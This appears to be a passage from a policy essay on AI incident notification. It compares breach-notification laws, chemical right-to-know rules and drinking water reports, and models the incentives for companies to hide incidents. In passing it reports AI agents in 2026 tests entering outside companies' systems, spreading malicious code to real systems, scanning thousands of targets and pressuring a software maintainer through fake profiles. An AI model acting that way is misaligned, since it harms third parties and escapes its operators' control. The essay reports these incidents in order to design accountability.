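Even so, the arrangement would suit AI incidents fairly well. A public notice about the malicious code from Anthropic's test, for example, could have given a contact address for owners who found traces of the code on their systems, and the press could have passed the notice on.

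### When coverage is good enough

News coverage can reasonably replace direct notice when nobody can identify the affected people, or when an incident affects a whole population in much the same way. It may also be the only notice available if the company responsible is unknown, hasn't discovered the incident or is hiding it. For example, a rule that made victims of anonymous deepfakes wait for direct notice would not help them, because nobody knows who should send it.

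News coverage is a poor substitute for direct notice when the company knows who the victims are and reporters don't. The news stories about Gemini named none of the three companies it had entered, so only Google or Irregular could have told them, and a private message would have taken little effort.

A notification law should not count press coverage as notice unless the company has first tried to reach the people it can identify. Otherwise OpenAI could claim to have informed Tumbler Ridge because the Wall Street Journal had exposed the company. If a company writes to people first, reporters can still examine what it left out, and the recipients will be better able to answer reporters' questions.

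## Whether people can use the notices they receive

The best evidence on direct notice comes from data breaches. For more than twenty years, US companies that lose control of people's personal data have had to write to them, so researchers have been able to study whether recipients read the letters, act on them and suffer less harm. The measured benefits are modest and depend on what recipients can do with the news, which varies widely among AI incidents.

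### California's 2002 law

In April 2002 a hacker got into computers run by California's payroll department, which held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees. The employees didn't find out for about two months, according to InformationWeek. Several of those weeks passed between the detection of the breach and the first report of it. The employment law firm Littler says state legislators' own records were in the database, which may help explain how quickly they passed a law, SB 1386.

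California's breach notification law took effect in July 2003. Skinner judged in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* that it was not yet a suitable model for national legislation on identity theft. Congress has never passed a general federal breach notification law, but all 50 states now have one.

California's rule covers a defined list of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, credit card number or medical details, or an email address together with its password. If an unauthorised person acquires such data unencrypted, the business must send each affected resident a plain-language letter titled "Notice of Data Breach". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data breaches* (2025) says the purpose is to let people take steps such as changing passwords, watching their accounts or placing a credit freeze, which makes it hard for a thief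 to borrow in their name.

For two decades, California required companies to tell people about a data breach only in "the most expedient time possible". Senator Melissa Hurtado complained that people might not hear of a breach for months or even a year. Her bill, SB 446, set a limit of 30 calendar days from discovery, effective 1 January 2026. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025) explains that a company may still take longer to meet the needs of law enforcement or to determine the scope of the breach. New York, Colorado and Florida also set 30 days, according to JD Supra's *California Amends Data Breach Notification Requirements* (2025).

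Industry mainly objected to a companion deadline in the original bill, which gave companies 15 days after discovering a larger breach to notify the state's attorney general. Companies said they often wouldn't know by then how many Californians were affected, so they would over-report and cause needless panic. AI developers make much the same argument for finishing an investigation before disclosing an incident.

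Breach laws put the duty to notify on whoever held the data. A contractor that stores records for another company must tell that company, which must then tell the individuals. This makes sense when the intruder is an anonymous criminal, who won't notify anyone. In several of the 2026 incidents, however, the intruder was a model whose developer had the staff to notify people. The laws place no equivalent duty on the company whose system broke in. At least two of the three organisations that Claude models entered had noticed nothing, so a 30-day limit counted from their discovery would not have started until Anthropic wrote to them.

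### Europe's two thresholds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has separate rules for telling the regulator and telling the people affected. Article 33 requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected individuals "without undue delay", but only if the risk to them is likely to be high. Helbing describes both duties in *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*.

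The message to individuals must describe the breach in clear and plain language, name a contact, and give the likely consequences and the measures the company has taken or proposes. *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* has three exceptions. A company need not write to people if encryption had already made the data unreadable, or if the company has since removed the high risk to them. If writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, it may publish a notice instead, as long as this informs people just as effectively. If a company has not told people, the authority can order it to do so.

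In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the first duty in its Digital Omnibus package. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72, and would report to the authority only if a breach was likely to cause a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling individuals (LexBlog, 2025). A compromise text by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, kept this change in May. The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October still included the 96-hour deadline (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). Negotiations couldn't begin until the European Parliament had a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing rules still applied in November 2026.

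Europe's data protection authorities support both changes. Their statement, the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, says the changes would considerably cut the administrative burden without affecting the protection of individuals' data. That seems a little optimistic. At present, when a company decides that a risk is real but not high, it must still tell the authority, which can disagree. Under the proposal, the same decision would keep the breach from both the authority and the individuals, so the authority couldn't overrule the decision because it wouldn't know about it. The Council's text softens this by asking for a common list of circumstances that count as high risk and by making companies keep records of every breach, though somebody would have to ask for the records.

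### The effect on identity theft

States adopted their laws in different years, so economists could estimate the laws' effect by comparing states. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports of identity theft made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compared changes in reports in states that adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't yet, which accounts for fixed differences between states and for national trends. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

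Breaches accounted for at most 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known, so the reduction comes to about 2% of all identity theft. At 2005 losses of $56 billion, that could still save more than a billion dollars a year. The estimate is not very stable, though. An earlier version, using data from 2002 to 2007, put the effect at only 2%, as Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

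Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* uses two decades of the same kind of data to examine what each state's law contained. It uses synthetic control, which compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity theft rates followed a similar path. The basic duty to tell consumers had only a small effect. Laws that also made companies notify a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches seem to have increased reports by 4%.

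This counts against the view that letters produce most of the benefit, but it doesn't show that letters are useless, because the laws that involved a regulator generally required letters too. A company that knows an official will read its notice may write a better one, or take more care of the data in the first place. The 4% has at least two possible explanations. People who get too many warnings may stop paying attention, or they may check their accounts more often and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. In the second case, the notices would be helping people even though they increased the number of reported thefts, and the other estimates would be too pessimistic.

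*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled" and quotes a remark by Telang, one of the three economists behind the 6.1% estimate, that little evidence supports or disputes it. State-level figures can't separate the effect of people protecting themselves from the effect of companies improving their security, so researchers have to ask the recipients to tell the two apart.

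### What recipients know and do

In *Now I'm a bit angry*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues showed 413 people up to three real breaches that had exposed their email addresses and other information. Of the participants, 73% had been in at least one known breach. They had been unaware of 74% of the breaches they saw. Some said they would now do something, but most thought the breach would not affect them.

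Low awareness doesn't prove that people ignore their letters, because some of the companies may never have sent one, and some participants may have read a notice years earlier and forgotten it. In either case, people didn't have the information when they needed it.

*Awareness, Intention, (In)Action* (Mayer, Zou and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the study, followed up with 108 of the participants to see whether they had done what they said they would. Many had not, because they forgot, thought it wasn't worth the effort, didn't much care, or felt that nothing they did would make a difference. That last attitude is probably what people usually mean by notice fatigue. The study didn't test whether receiving more notices causes it, and Kesari's result on low-risk breaches is the closest thing to a large-scale test.

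Part of the problem is how the notices are written. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 notices that companies had sent to US consumers. The notices were long and required advanced reading skills. Many played down or obscured how likely the reader was to be affected. They often put the recommended steps in long paragraphs and gave little guidance on which were urgent or which to take first. Companies that fear lawsuits have reasons to write this way, and a law that specifies a notice's headings can't do much about its tone.

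Better wording helps somewhat. In *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,386 people whose passwords had leaked. Participants received a warning about what could go wrong, instructions for changing the password, both or neither. The warning made people more likely to say they would change the password, but only the warning and instructions together made them more likely to do it. Both effects were small, even though this was close to an ideal case for a notice, with one simple, free and fairly quick step to take.

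### A worked example

Suppose a company notifies 100,000 people of a breach, and 2% of them, or 2,000, would otherwise suffer a harm such as a fraudulent loan. If 30% of recipients act, and acting prevents the harm half the time, the notices prevent 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 300 harms. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that those who would be harmed are as likely to act as everyone else.

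| Share who act | People who act | Harms avoided | Harms that still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 50 | 1,950 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 300 | 1,700 |
| 60% | 60,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A clearer letter gets more people to act, which moves the company down the table and increases the benefit in proportion. Speed matters just as much. If half of the frauds happen before the letter arrives, the 300 falls to 150, just as it would if half of the people who acted had thrown the letter away.

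In every row, 100 people act for each harm avoided. If each spends half an hour on it, preventing one fraud takes 50 hours of other people's time, which most people would consider worthwhile. But if only one recipient in a thousand were in danger, 2,000 people would have to spend a total of 1,000 hours to prevent one harm, and 1,999 of them would learn that these letters are usually a waste of time. This is the best argument for the GDPR's high-risk threshold. Better wording would not improve the ratio, because it depends only on how likely the harm is and how well the protective step works.

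### What recipients could do after an AI incident

When an AI incident exposes personal data, the evidence from data breaches applies directly, including its discouraging parts. What recipients can do after a notice depends on which data was exposed. A leaked password is unusually easy to deal with because its owner can replace it, but a patient can't make a leaked diagnosis private again.

The case for direct notice is probably stronger for faulty decisions than for breaches. Suppose a bug in hiring software affects 2,000 rejected applicants, 400 of whom should have gone through. If the employer tells all of them and 30% ask for a review, it will receive 600 requests, about 120 of them from people who were wrongly rejected. If reviewers correct 80% of those 120 decisions, 96 people get another chance. That is about one in six of the people who ask, compared with one in a hundred in the breach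 example. The rate is higher because the harm is concentrated and the remedy works, at least until the employer fills the job.

Existing law does little to bring this about. The GDPR gives people the right to contest many decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, but someone who doesn't know that the software malfunctioned has little reason to use that right. The duty to notify doesn't help either, because the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, and software can reject the wrong people while remaining secure. This gap may matter more in future, because the Council's May text would clarify that a company may fully automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it.

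The employer in this example could also reassess all 2,000 applications itself. At the same success rate, it would correct 320 decisions instead of 96, and nobody would have to understand a letter or find the time to appeal. A company that can undo the harm on its own should do so, then write to the people affected to say what has changed. Inviting them to appeal is a poor substitute, since those with the least time or confidence are probably the least likely to reply.

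A letter to every Australian after the intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal would not have prevented any harm, because citizens had nothing of their own to protect. OpenAI's message could prevent harm only by reaching Services Australia, which could secure the portal and the data.

Notices to organisations therefore work differently from those in the table. When a company writes to 100,000 people, one wrong address loses one reader, but when it writes to a single agency, as OpenAI did, a wrong address can mean that nobody reads the notice. On the other hand, organisations usually employ someone whose job is to act on such notices and who can follow technical detail that would confuse most consumers. The studies of consumer letters therefore probably understate how useful notice would be to a firm like Hugging Face, though there seems to be no comparable research on organisations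 to confirm this.

After some incidents, the person notified has a decision to make rather than something to repair. The maintainer whom an agent pressured through fake online profiles could stop answering those profiles and recheck the code they had recommended. Both steps take little effort, but no one would think to take them without knowing what had happened.

### Whether a notice is worth sending when nothing can be done

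Supporters of direct notice can reply that this arithmetic is irrelevant, because people have a claim to know what a company's system did to them even if they can do nothing about it.

The GDPR mostly rejects this. A company that has removed the high risk to individuals no longer has to tell them about the breach, however serious it was at the time. Under the regulation, notice is a safety measure, so it has no function once the danger has passed. By that standard, Australia's citizens had no claim to be told individually about the portal, and neither did the murder victim's family in the Philadelphia case.

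Yet some of the breach research supports the reply. Many participants in the study by Mayer and colleagues blamed their own email habits or poor security for their exposure. Only 14% correctly blamed outside causes, such as the company that lost the data or the hackers who took it. A plain letter would have corrected that mistake even if the data could not be recovered. An applicant rejected by faulty software may likewise conclude that she isn't good enough for the job, and still believe it after the vacancy has closed.

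A notice can also help people it fails to protect. In the example above, 1,700 people still suffer fraud when 30% of recipients act, but they have a dated letter in which the company admits it lost their details. The letter could help them dispute with a bank a loan they never took out. A notice could also help the victim of an AI system seek compensation or explain to her own customers what happened to their records.

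The reply is partly right, but it assumes that an extra notice does almost no harm. Each letter that gives readers nothing to do leaves them with less attention for the next one, and the sender doesn't bear that loss. Low-risk breach letters may already have led people to ignore breach notices, and a duty to notify people of every trivial AI incident would probably have the same effect on AI notices.

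How much notice a person is owed when they can do nothing about an incident seems to depend on whether it singled them out. The intrusion into the Medicare portal affected every Australian equally and slightly, so a prompt public statement would have respected their claim to know roughly as well as millions of letters would have. But the false tip in the Philadelphia case concerned the death of the family's own relative, and a public statement that leaves out the name of the case gives them less information than they are entitled to ask for.

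## Whether telling communities changes how companies behave

Having to notify people may change how a company behaves, even if those people can't act on the notice. Managers who know they will have to tell the neighbours about every leak from their plant may spend more on preventing leaks. US laws on chemicals and drinking water offer the best test of this idea, because they have required such disclosures for decades and economists have measured how companies and utilities responded.

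### From Bhopal to the 1986 Act

On the night of 2 December 1984, a runaway chemical reaction at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas. Over 90 minutes the gas spread along the ground through the surrounding settlements, where it may have reached more than 200,000 people, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* puts the death toll at more than 3,800. The site was zoned for light industry and shops, so residents could not have learned of the danger from the zoning.

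The following year, a toxic release at a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 134 people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, as the Environmental Protection Agency's *Guide to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025) explains.

Before EPCRA, American plants already had to report releases of hazardous substances to the federal government. But they did not have to tell the authorities in the community where the substance was drifting, according to EPA's *EPCRA Section 304* (2022). The AI laws of 2026 are at roughly the same stage, requiring companies to report incidents to the government but not to the communities affected.

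The 1986 Act added a requirement to notify local officials in an emergency and a yearly public register of toxic releases. People often call both "right to know", but they serve different purposes, and the evidence on how companies behave concerns only the register.

### The emergency call

Under section 304 of the Act, a plant that releases more than a set amount of a listed substance must immediately alert the state's emergency commission and the emergency coordinator of every local committee whose area the release is likely to affect. It can do this by means such as telephone, radio or in person. The threshold ranges from 1 to 5,000 pounds in 24 hours, depending on the substance, and the plant must report even if nobody is hurt. The law exempts releases that expose only people on the plant's own site.

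The chemical rule's trigger is very different from California's trigger for AI, which in most of its forms requires deaths, injuries or enormous damage. An AI rule based on the chemical one would depend on whether something had got out and how much, so it would cover the break-ins of 2026 but not an agent that misbehaved only on its developer's own computers.

The caller must say what escaped, how much, when, for how long, and whether it went into air, water or land. The caller must also give the health risks, the precautions people should take and a contact for more information. The plant has to give these details only as far as it knows them at the time, so it has no excuse to wait for its investigation to finish, as OpenAI did before telling Australia. The plant can't withhold the chemical's identity as a trade secret, which the Act allows in some other reports. A written follow-up is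 due within 30 days, and the public can read it.

Strictly speaking, this is regulator-first reporting, since the plant calls officials rather than its neighbours. But the local committee is an unusual authority because its members must include emergency officials, plant representatives, community groups and the media. Before any accident, it must write a plan that lists nearby schools and hospitals and explains how to determine which people a release would reach. When the plant calls, the coordinator can carry out the plan and, if necessary, warn residents, evacuate them or tell them to stay indoors.

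A relay like this fails if it leaves out someone important. In January 2014 a leaking tank in Charleston, West Virginia, released 11,000 gallons of industrial chemicals into the Elk River, a mile and a half upstream of a water company's intake. About 300,000 people lost safe tap water for more than two weeks, and about 600 sought medical attention. In 2018 Congress added a requirement to the Act that the state commission promptly alert the state's drinking-water agency, which must forward the notice to any water supplier whose source the release has affected.

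Residents may also hear nothing from the agencies that are supposed to inform them. *Residents’ experiences during a hydrogen sulfide crisis in Carson, California* describes people who could smell the gas and received little or no explanation. A few thought the smell came from their own property. One man moved to another city before he realised the whole community had the same problem.

### The Aarhus Convention

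The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information negotiated through a United Nations body for Europe, requires governments to warn people about imminent threats to human health or the environment. Under Article 5, governments must give people who may be affected any information a public authority holds that could help those people prevent or reduce the harm, and must do so "immediately and without delay" (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, 2005).

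This wording covers the warning but not the analysis of what went wrong. A similar duty on the EU's AI Office would fill an obvious gap, since the office does not have to contact the victims it reads about, but the duty would apply only while a threat remained. The Philadelphia police would not have qualified for a warning, because the false tip was already in their spam folder.

The treaty requires much less of companies. Governments need only "encourage" businesses with a significant environmental impact to inform the public. Mason (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Environmental Rights*, argues that leaving private companies out of the binding duties has weakened citizens' access to information. Authorities can pass on only the information they hold, so a duty to warn the public achieves little unless someone has a duty to report to them. The treaty does require governments to set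 up mandatory systems for informing authorities about activities that may significantly affect the environment, but it leaves the details to national law.

### The yearly register

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the toxic chemicals that individual plants release. Plants in the covered industries report each year if they have at least ten full-time staff and handle more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. The list now has over 800 chemicals and chemical categories. Reports for one calendar year are due by 1 July of the next, so a leak in January can take 18 months to appear. The inventory is therefore too slow to serve as a warning, but investors, journalists and neighbours can use it to compare plants.

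Investors seem to have reacted when the register's first figures came out in June 1989. According to *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995), companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million more in stock value that day than the general movement of the market would predict. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day their emissions data were published later reduced their emissions more than others in their industry. The obvious explanation is that managers wanted to avoid another fall. But these companies may also have had the cheapest improvements still to make, and might have made some of them anyway.

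### Why the register can't take all the credit

Reported toxic releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Supporters of disclosure often cite declines like this, but nobody had tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. The figures for the first year are also widely considered unreliable.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, looked for other causes by studying petroleum refineries. The refineries really had become cleaner, but their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which the government regulated directly. Toxic air releases also depended on how strict the local rules on those pollutants were. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have been a by-product of conventional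 regulation. Refineries were also cleaner in states with their own targets for reducing toxic pollution.

Bui also found that earlier studies of share prices had treated each company as a separate piece of evidence, which made their results look more certain than they were. Every company's figures came out on the same day, so any other news that moved the market that day would have affected many of the companies together. After Bui corrected for this, the share-price effect for petroleum companies was no longer statistically significant. The correction covers only one industry and doesn't prove Hamilton was wrong about the rest, but it weakens the claim that investors punished polluters.

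Bui still thought the register had probably helped, most likely because state and local governments used the figures to write stricter rules. If so, the register worked more by informing officials who were free to act than by embarrassing companies. Households may also have paid some attention. Earlier research had found no effect of the reported releases on Massachusetts house prices, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that additional register data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

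Another difficulty is that companies report their own figures. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in measured pollution. They also checked whether the first digits of the reported numbers followed a pattern found in many natural collections of figures, in which about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Numbers that people invent or guess tend not to follow this pattern. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it, which suggests that plants were not estimating their emissions of those chemicals accurately.

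Errors can also overstate the danger. In Portland, emissions data on the EPA's website seemed to reveal a hot spot of cancer-causing air, but when ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate, the hot spot turned out not to exist. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) offers some evidence that the data have become more accurate, at least for lead. But a public register of AI incidents would probably have similar errors, particularly in its first few years.

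### Water reports in Massachusetts

Drinking water offers a better test because researchers depend less on a company's estimate of its own pollution. A supplier breaks the rules when a contaminant exceeds a legal limit or the supplier skips a required treatment. The law also imposed different duties on suppliers of different sizes, which gives researchers a comparison group.

In 1996 Congress required community water suppliers to prepare a yearly report for their customers, listing the contaminants they detected and any violations of the standards. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers that served 10,000 or more people had to mail the report to households. Smaller suppliers only had to make it available.

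The Massachusetts study, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Much like the research on breach notification laws, it compared the change in violations at large suppliers after the rule began with the change at small ones. The model also allowed for gradual differences between larger and smaller suppliers, since a big utility may find new standards easier to meet.

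Before 1998, a large water supplier violated drinking water standards about once every two years. Bennear and Olmstead report in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that requiring suppliers to mail reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. For ten large suppliers, that would mean a combined total of about three violations a year instead of about five.

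The suppliers already had to report their violations to the state, but their conduct improved when their customers were told too. Like the research on newspaper closures, this is evidence against relying only on reports to officials.

It is less clear why telling customers helped. They could hardly take their business elsewhere, because a household can't choose its water company and drinking water is a tiny share of the water it buys. The suppliers also learned nothing new about their own violations from the reports. Bennear and Olmstead therefore thought the most likely explanation was political, and that suppliers cleaned up because they faced or expected complaints from residents.

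The study covers only one state and has too few suppliers in each size class to measure the effects of mailing, publishing and posting online separately. Some small suppliers may have mailed reports voluntarily, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect. Comparing suppliers across a size threshold can also mislead if something else changed at that threshold in the same year.

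### The same test across the country

The two researchers later repeated the work nationally with Jonathan Baker. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) used records for 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. Nationally, the smallest suppliers only had to offer the report on request. Those with more than 500 customers had to publish it, such as in a local newspaper, and larger ones had to mail it and then also post it online.

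The researchers matched each supplier above a threshold with one below it that had a similar record of health violations, the same type of ownership and water source, and was in the same region. They compared the changes after 1998. They also ran a second analysis with all three duties in one model, to see what each added to the one before.

| Duty | Suppliers | Effect in separate comparisons | Effect in the combined model |
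|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the report | More than 500 customers | About 33% fewer health violations | A similar reduction |
| Mail it to households | 10,000 or more | No significant effect | A small further reduction |
| Post it online | 100,000 or more | A significant reduction | No further effect |

Having to publish made a clear difference, but the two methods give different results on whether mailing added anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure itself mattered and that its format made little difference. The Massachusetts result is therefore weak evidence that a letter to each household improves conduct more than a newspaper notice. Someone who wants AI companies to write to every affected party needs other reasons, such as giving people a chance to protect themselves.

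The 33% reduction amounts to only about 0.04 fewer violations per supplier per year. In the raw figures, roughly two-fifths of the gap arose because violations rose slightly among the small suppliers. The method assumes that the larger suppliers would have seen the same rise without the rule. That is plausible, because the two groups showed no sign of diverging when the researchers tested false start dates for the rule in each year from 1994 to 1997.

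A harder problem is that the effect of publishing disappears in the researchers' fuller model when the analysis leaves out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers. Larger suppliers apparently account for much of the improvement, and they were the ones that also had to mail their reports, so the national study can't completely rule out an effect of the mailings.

The improvement lasted at least until 2001, when the data end. It did not consistently depend on the income, race, education or politics of the people in the area, although wealthier or better-educated customers might be expected to complain more effectively. Baker and colleagues therefore moved away from the political explanation and now think it most likely that suppliers learned from the process and improved their operations. That seems doubtful to me because, by their own account, the smallest suppliers also had to prepare reports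 and should have learned something too. Managers may also worry about complaints even when their customers are not rich.

Disclosure seems to change how companies behave even when most people would struggle to read the reports. *Poor accessibility of water utilities’ consumer confidence reports*, from the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, describes an analysis of 268 reports in which suppliers of all sizes scored poorly on accessibility. That is bad for customers who want to know whether to boil their water. But a supplier can't predict who will read its report, and one determined customer or local journalist may be enough to cause it trouble.

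Recorded violations can fall without the water getting cleaner. Baker and colleagues checked whether suppliers had killed more bacteria by adding chemicals that leave harmful by-products, and found no increase in violations for the by-products regulated at the time. They could not check whether suppliers had timed their tests to avoid finding contamination, as earlier research found some had done.

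### Which AI incidents resemble a chemical release

Unlike a chemical plant, an AI agent has no surrounding community that officials can identify. It can enter computers in several countries within an hour, and their owners may have nothing in common except a piece of software. The water studies have a similar limit as evidence about AI, because a water supplier answers to people who live in its area, vote there and pay its bills. The owner of a server that somebody else's agent has entered may have no vote or contract with which to put pressure on the developer.

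The closest match among the 2026 incidents is the malicious code that ran on 15 real systems during one of Anthropic's tests. The code reached them through a public software registry, which many programmers rely on much as Charleston relied on the Elk River. Once something harmful enters the shared supply, everyone who draws on it is at risk until they hear about it. The registry's operators, like the water company, can stop the supply, and their records may help show who has already downloaded the code.

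Community notification also suits failures at a single institution whose clients are known. If a hospital's AI software gives wrong doses, the hospital's location is known, it has a list of patients, and there is a public health department nearby. Where AI controls something physical, existing law may be enough. If an AI system opens a valve and a plant releases chlorine, the plant has to report the release by telephone, just as it would if an employee had opened the valve.

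Most of the other intrusions, such as those into the Medicare portal and the companies that Gemini entered, do not involve a local community. Nobody needs to evacuate, and the developer can identify and contact the victim without a committee. The Tumbler Ridge case did involve a local community, but OpenAI had not released anything into it, and the families needed an honest account of what the company knew more than they needed a warning.

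Slow harms are more like a factory's routine emissions. A teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot over many conversations, just as a neighbour becomes ill after many days of smoke, so a telephone call after each event would be pointless. A yearly count could still be useful if every company used the same definition. It would let outsiders see which chatbot most often encouraged self-harm when users talked about it, which they can't learn from the few cases that reach the press.

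Such a register would have to name the companies, unlike California's anonymised yearly summary. The inventory identifies individual plants. Without those names, Hamilton could not have studied the companies' share prices, and newspapers could not have reported on specific polluters. A public register can still leave out some details, just as separate rules limit what is published about chemical accident scenarios.

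Public reporting of AI incidents would also need a unit of measurement. Chemical plants report their releases in pounds, but there is no agreed way to count what an AI agent does. The test in which a Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 targets could count as one event or thousands, depending on the rule, and companies would prefer the rule that gave the smaller number.

An AI developer that keeps full logs can look up what its agent did, as Anthropic did in July, whereas chemical plants often can't measure a release directly. They may have to estimate it by subtracting what ended up in the product from what they bought, a method that the National Academies examined as a check on reported figures. Logs won't show everything that happened to the people affected, but they are a better starting point than this kind of estimate.

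Even a good register might not move share prices, since a loss of $4.1 million would be too small to notice in the value of Google's parent company. The more promising route is through local and state governments, which Bui found most likely used refineries' published figures to tighten their rules. That could work for AI too, but no study seems to have measured yet whether a duty to disclose has changed how AI developers behave.

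### Who could do the committee's job

For break-ins and malicious code, the nearest equivalent to a local emergency committee is a national cybersecurity agency, such as CISA in the United States. Its staff can understand a technical report, and a system owner is more likely to believe a warning from them than from an unknown company whose agent has just broken in. For medical software, the natural choice is a health department, which already knows the hospitals in its area. A single AI authority is unlikely to know both who maintains a software package and which clinic uses a diagnostic tool.

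An existing agency would still lack some of what makes the committees useful. The EPA advises the committees to assign someone to take the calls or to set up a 24-hour line, and to give every plant in their district the number before anything goes wrong. If Australia had had such a line, OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal might not have sat unread in a tip-off inbox.

The law also gives community groups and the media seats on a chemical committee, which makes it harder for officials to withhold news of a release. A cybersecurity agency might be inclined to withhold such news while it investigates, so an agency that took on this role for AI incidents would need an explicit duty to warn the people at risk, like the one in the Aarhus Convention. It would also need to revise its list of contacts after each incident, because the chemical law was 32 years old before Congress required anyone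 to tell the water company downstream about a release.

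## Whether a duty to tell makes companies hide incidents

A company that must tell people whenever its AI system harms them has a reason to hide the harm. It may conceal an incident it already knows about, or check its records less carefully so that it has nothing to report. The temptation depends on how much telling people would hurt the company, how likely outsiders are to find out anyway, and what happens to the company if they do.

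### When hiding pays

Suppose that telling people about an incident costs a company D in compensation, legal fees and lost business. If the company hides the incident, there is a chance p that it comes out anyway, and the company then pays D plus a penalty F for the concealment. On average, hiding costs p(D + F).

Suppose an incident costs a company D once it becomes known, a hidden incident comes out with probability p, and the company then also pays a penalty F for hiding it. A company that weighs only money will tell if D is no greater than p(D + F), so F must be at least D(1 − p)/p. If D is $20 million, p is 0.3 and there is no penalty, hiding costs $6 million on average, which is $14 million less than telling. The penalty has to reach about $47 million before telling is cheaper. If p is 0.8, a penalty of $5 million is enough.

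| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if telling costs $20 million | Highest cost of telling at which a $1 million penalty is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million | $110,000 |
| 30% | $47 million | $430,000 |
| 50% | $20 million | $1 million |
| 80% | $5 million | $4 million |
| 95% | $1.1 million | $19 million |

The last column uses the maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation. A prosecutor might count several violations in one cover-up, such as a missed report and a false statement, but would need 47 to reach the penalty in the 30% row.

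F covers everything a company suffers because it hid the incident, and lost trust may do far more damage than a fine. The formula still leaves out a good deal. Some employees won't lie for their employer even if lying would benefit the company. But the executive who decides to hide an incident may have left before anyone finds out, and so may not care much about the company's expected losses.

The harm to a company from disclosing an incident depends partly on who is told. A confidential report to a regulator may do little damage, while a letter to a victim can start a lawsuit. A duty to notify victims directly therefore gives companies more reason to hide incidents than a duty to tell regulators in confidence.

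Lawmakers can reduce the temptation to hide incidents by lowering the cost of telling. Suppose a safe harbour cuts that cost by S, but a company that hides an incident still faces all of D if the incident comes out. The company will then tell even without a penalty, provided that S is at least (1 − p)D. In the example with p at 0.3, that is $14 million of the $20 million. If the saving comes out of victims' compensation, though, the victims bear the cost of the incentive.

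IAPS proposes a liability safe harbour of this kind. It also describes a possible bond, which developers would pay on joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The bond would work like a penalty collected in advance. The scheme would also share risk information only with developers that contribute their own, so a company that reported nothing would learn less from others' mistakes.

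### What raises the chance of discovery

The more people who know about an incident, the harder it is to hide. If three employees know and each has an independent 10% chance of telling a reporter or an official, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With a dozen employees, about as many as debated the Tumbler Ridge account at OpenAI, the chance is 72%.

Whistleblower protection makes each insider more likely to speak. If it raises each one's chance of speaking from 10% to 20%, the chance of discovery with three insiders rises from 27% to 49%, and the penalty needed in the $20 million example falls from about $54 million to $21 million. Protecting employees may therefore deter concealment as much as more than doubling the fine would, and it is probably easier to pass into law. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but in practice they often influence each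 other's decisions.

Logs preserve evidence after people forget or leave the company. According to Hoefer, the federal incident practices of October 2026 call for tamper-resistant logs, which a company can't edit once it realises what they contain. But a log that no outsider reads does little to raise p, so an outsider also has to audit it.

Random audits would be a poor way to find rare incidents. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If each incident was confined to one run, an auditor who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. An auditor would do better to search all the logs for signs of an incident, such as connections to addresses outside the test environment.

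Victims can also expose a company if they can work out whose agent entered their systems. GovAI recommends more reliable attribution, which would make hiding an incident riskier even for a company with loyal staff and no auditor.

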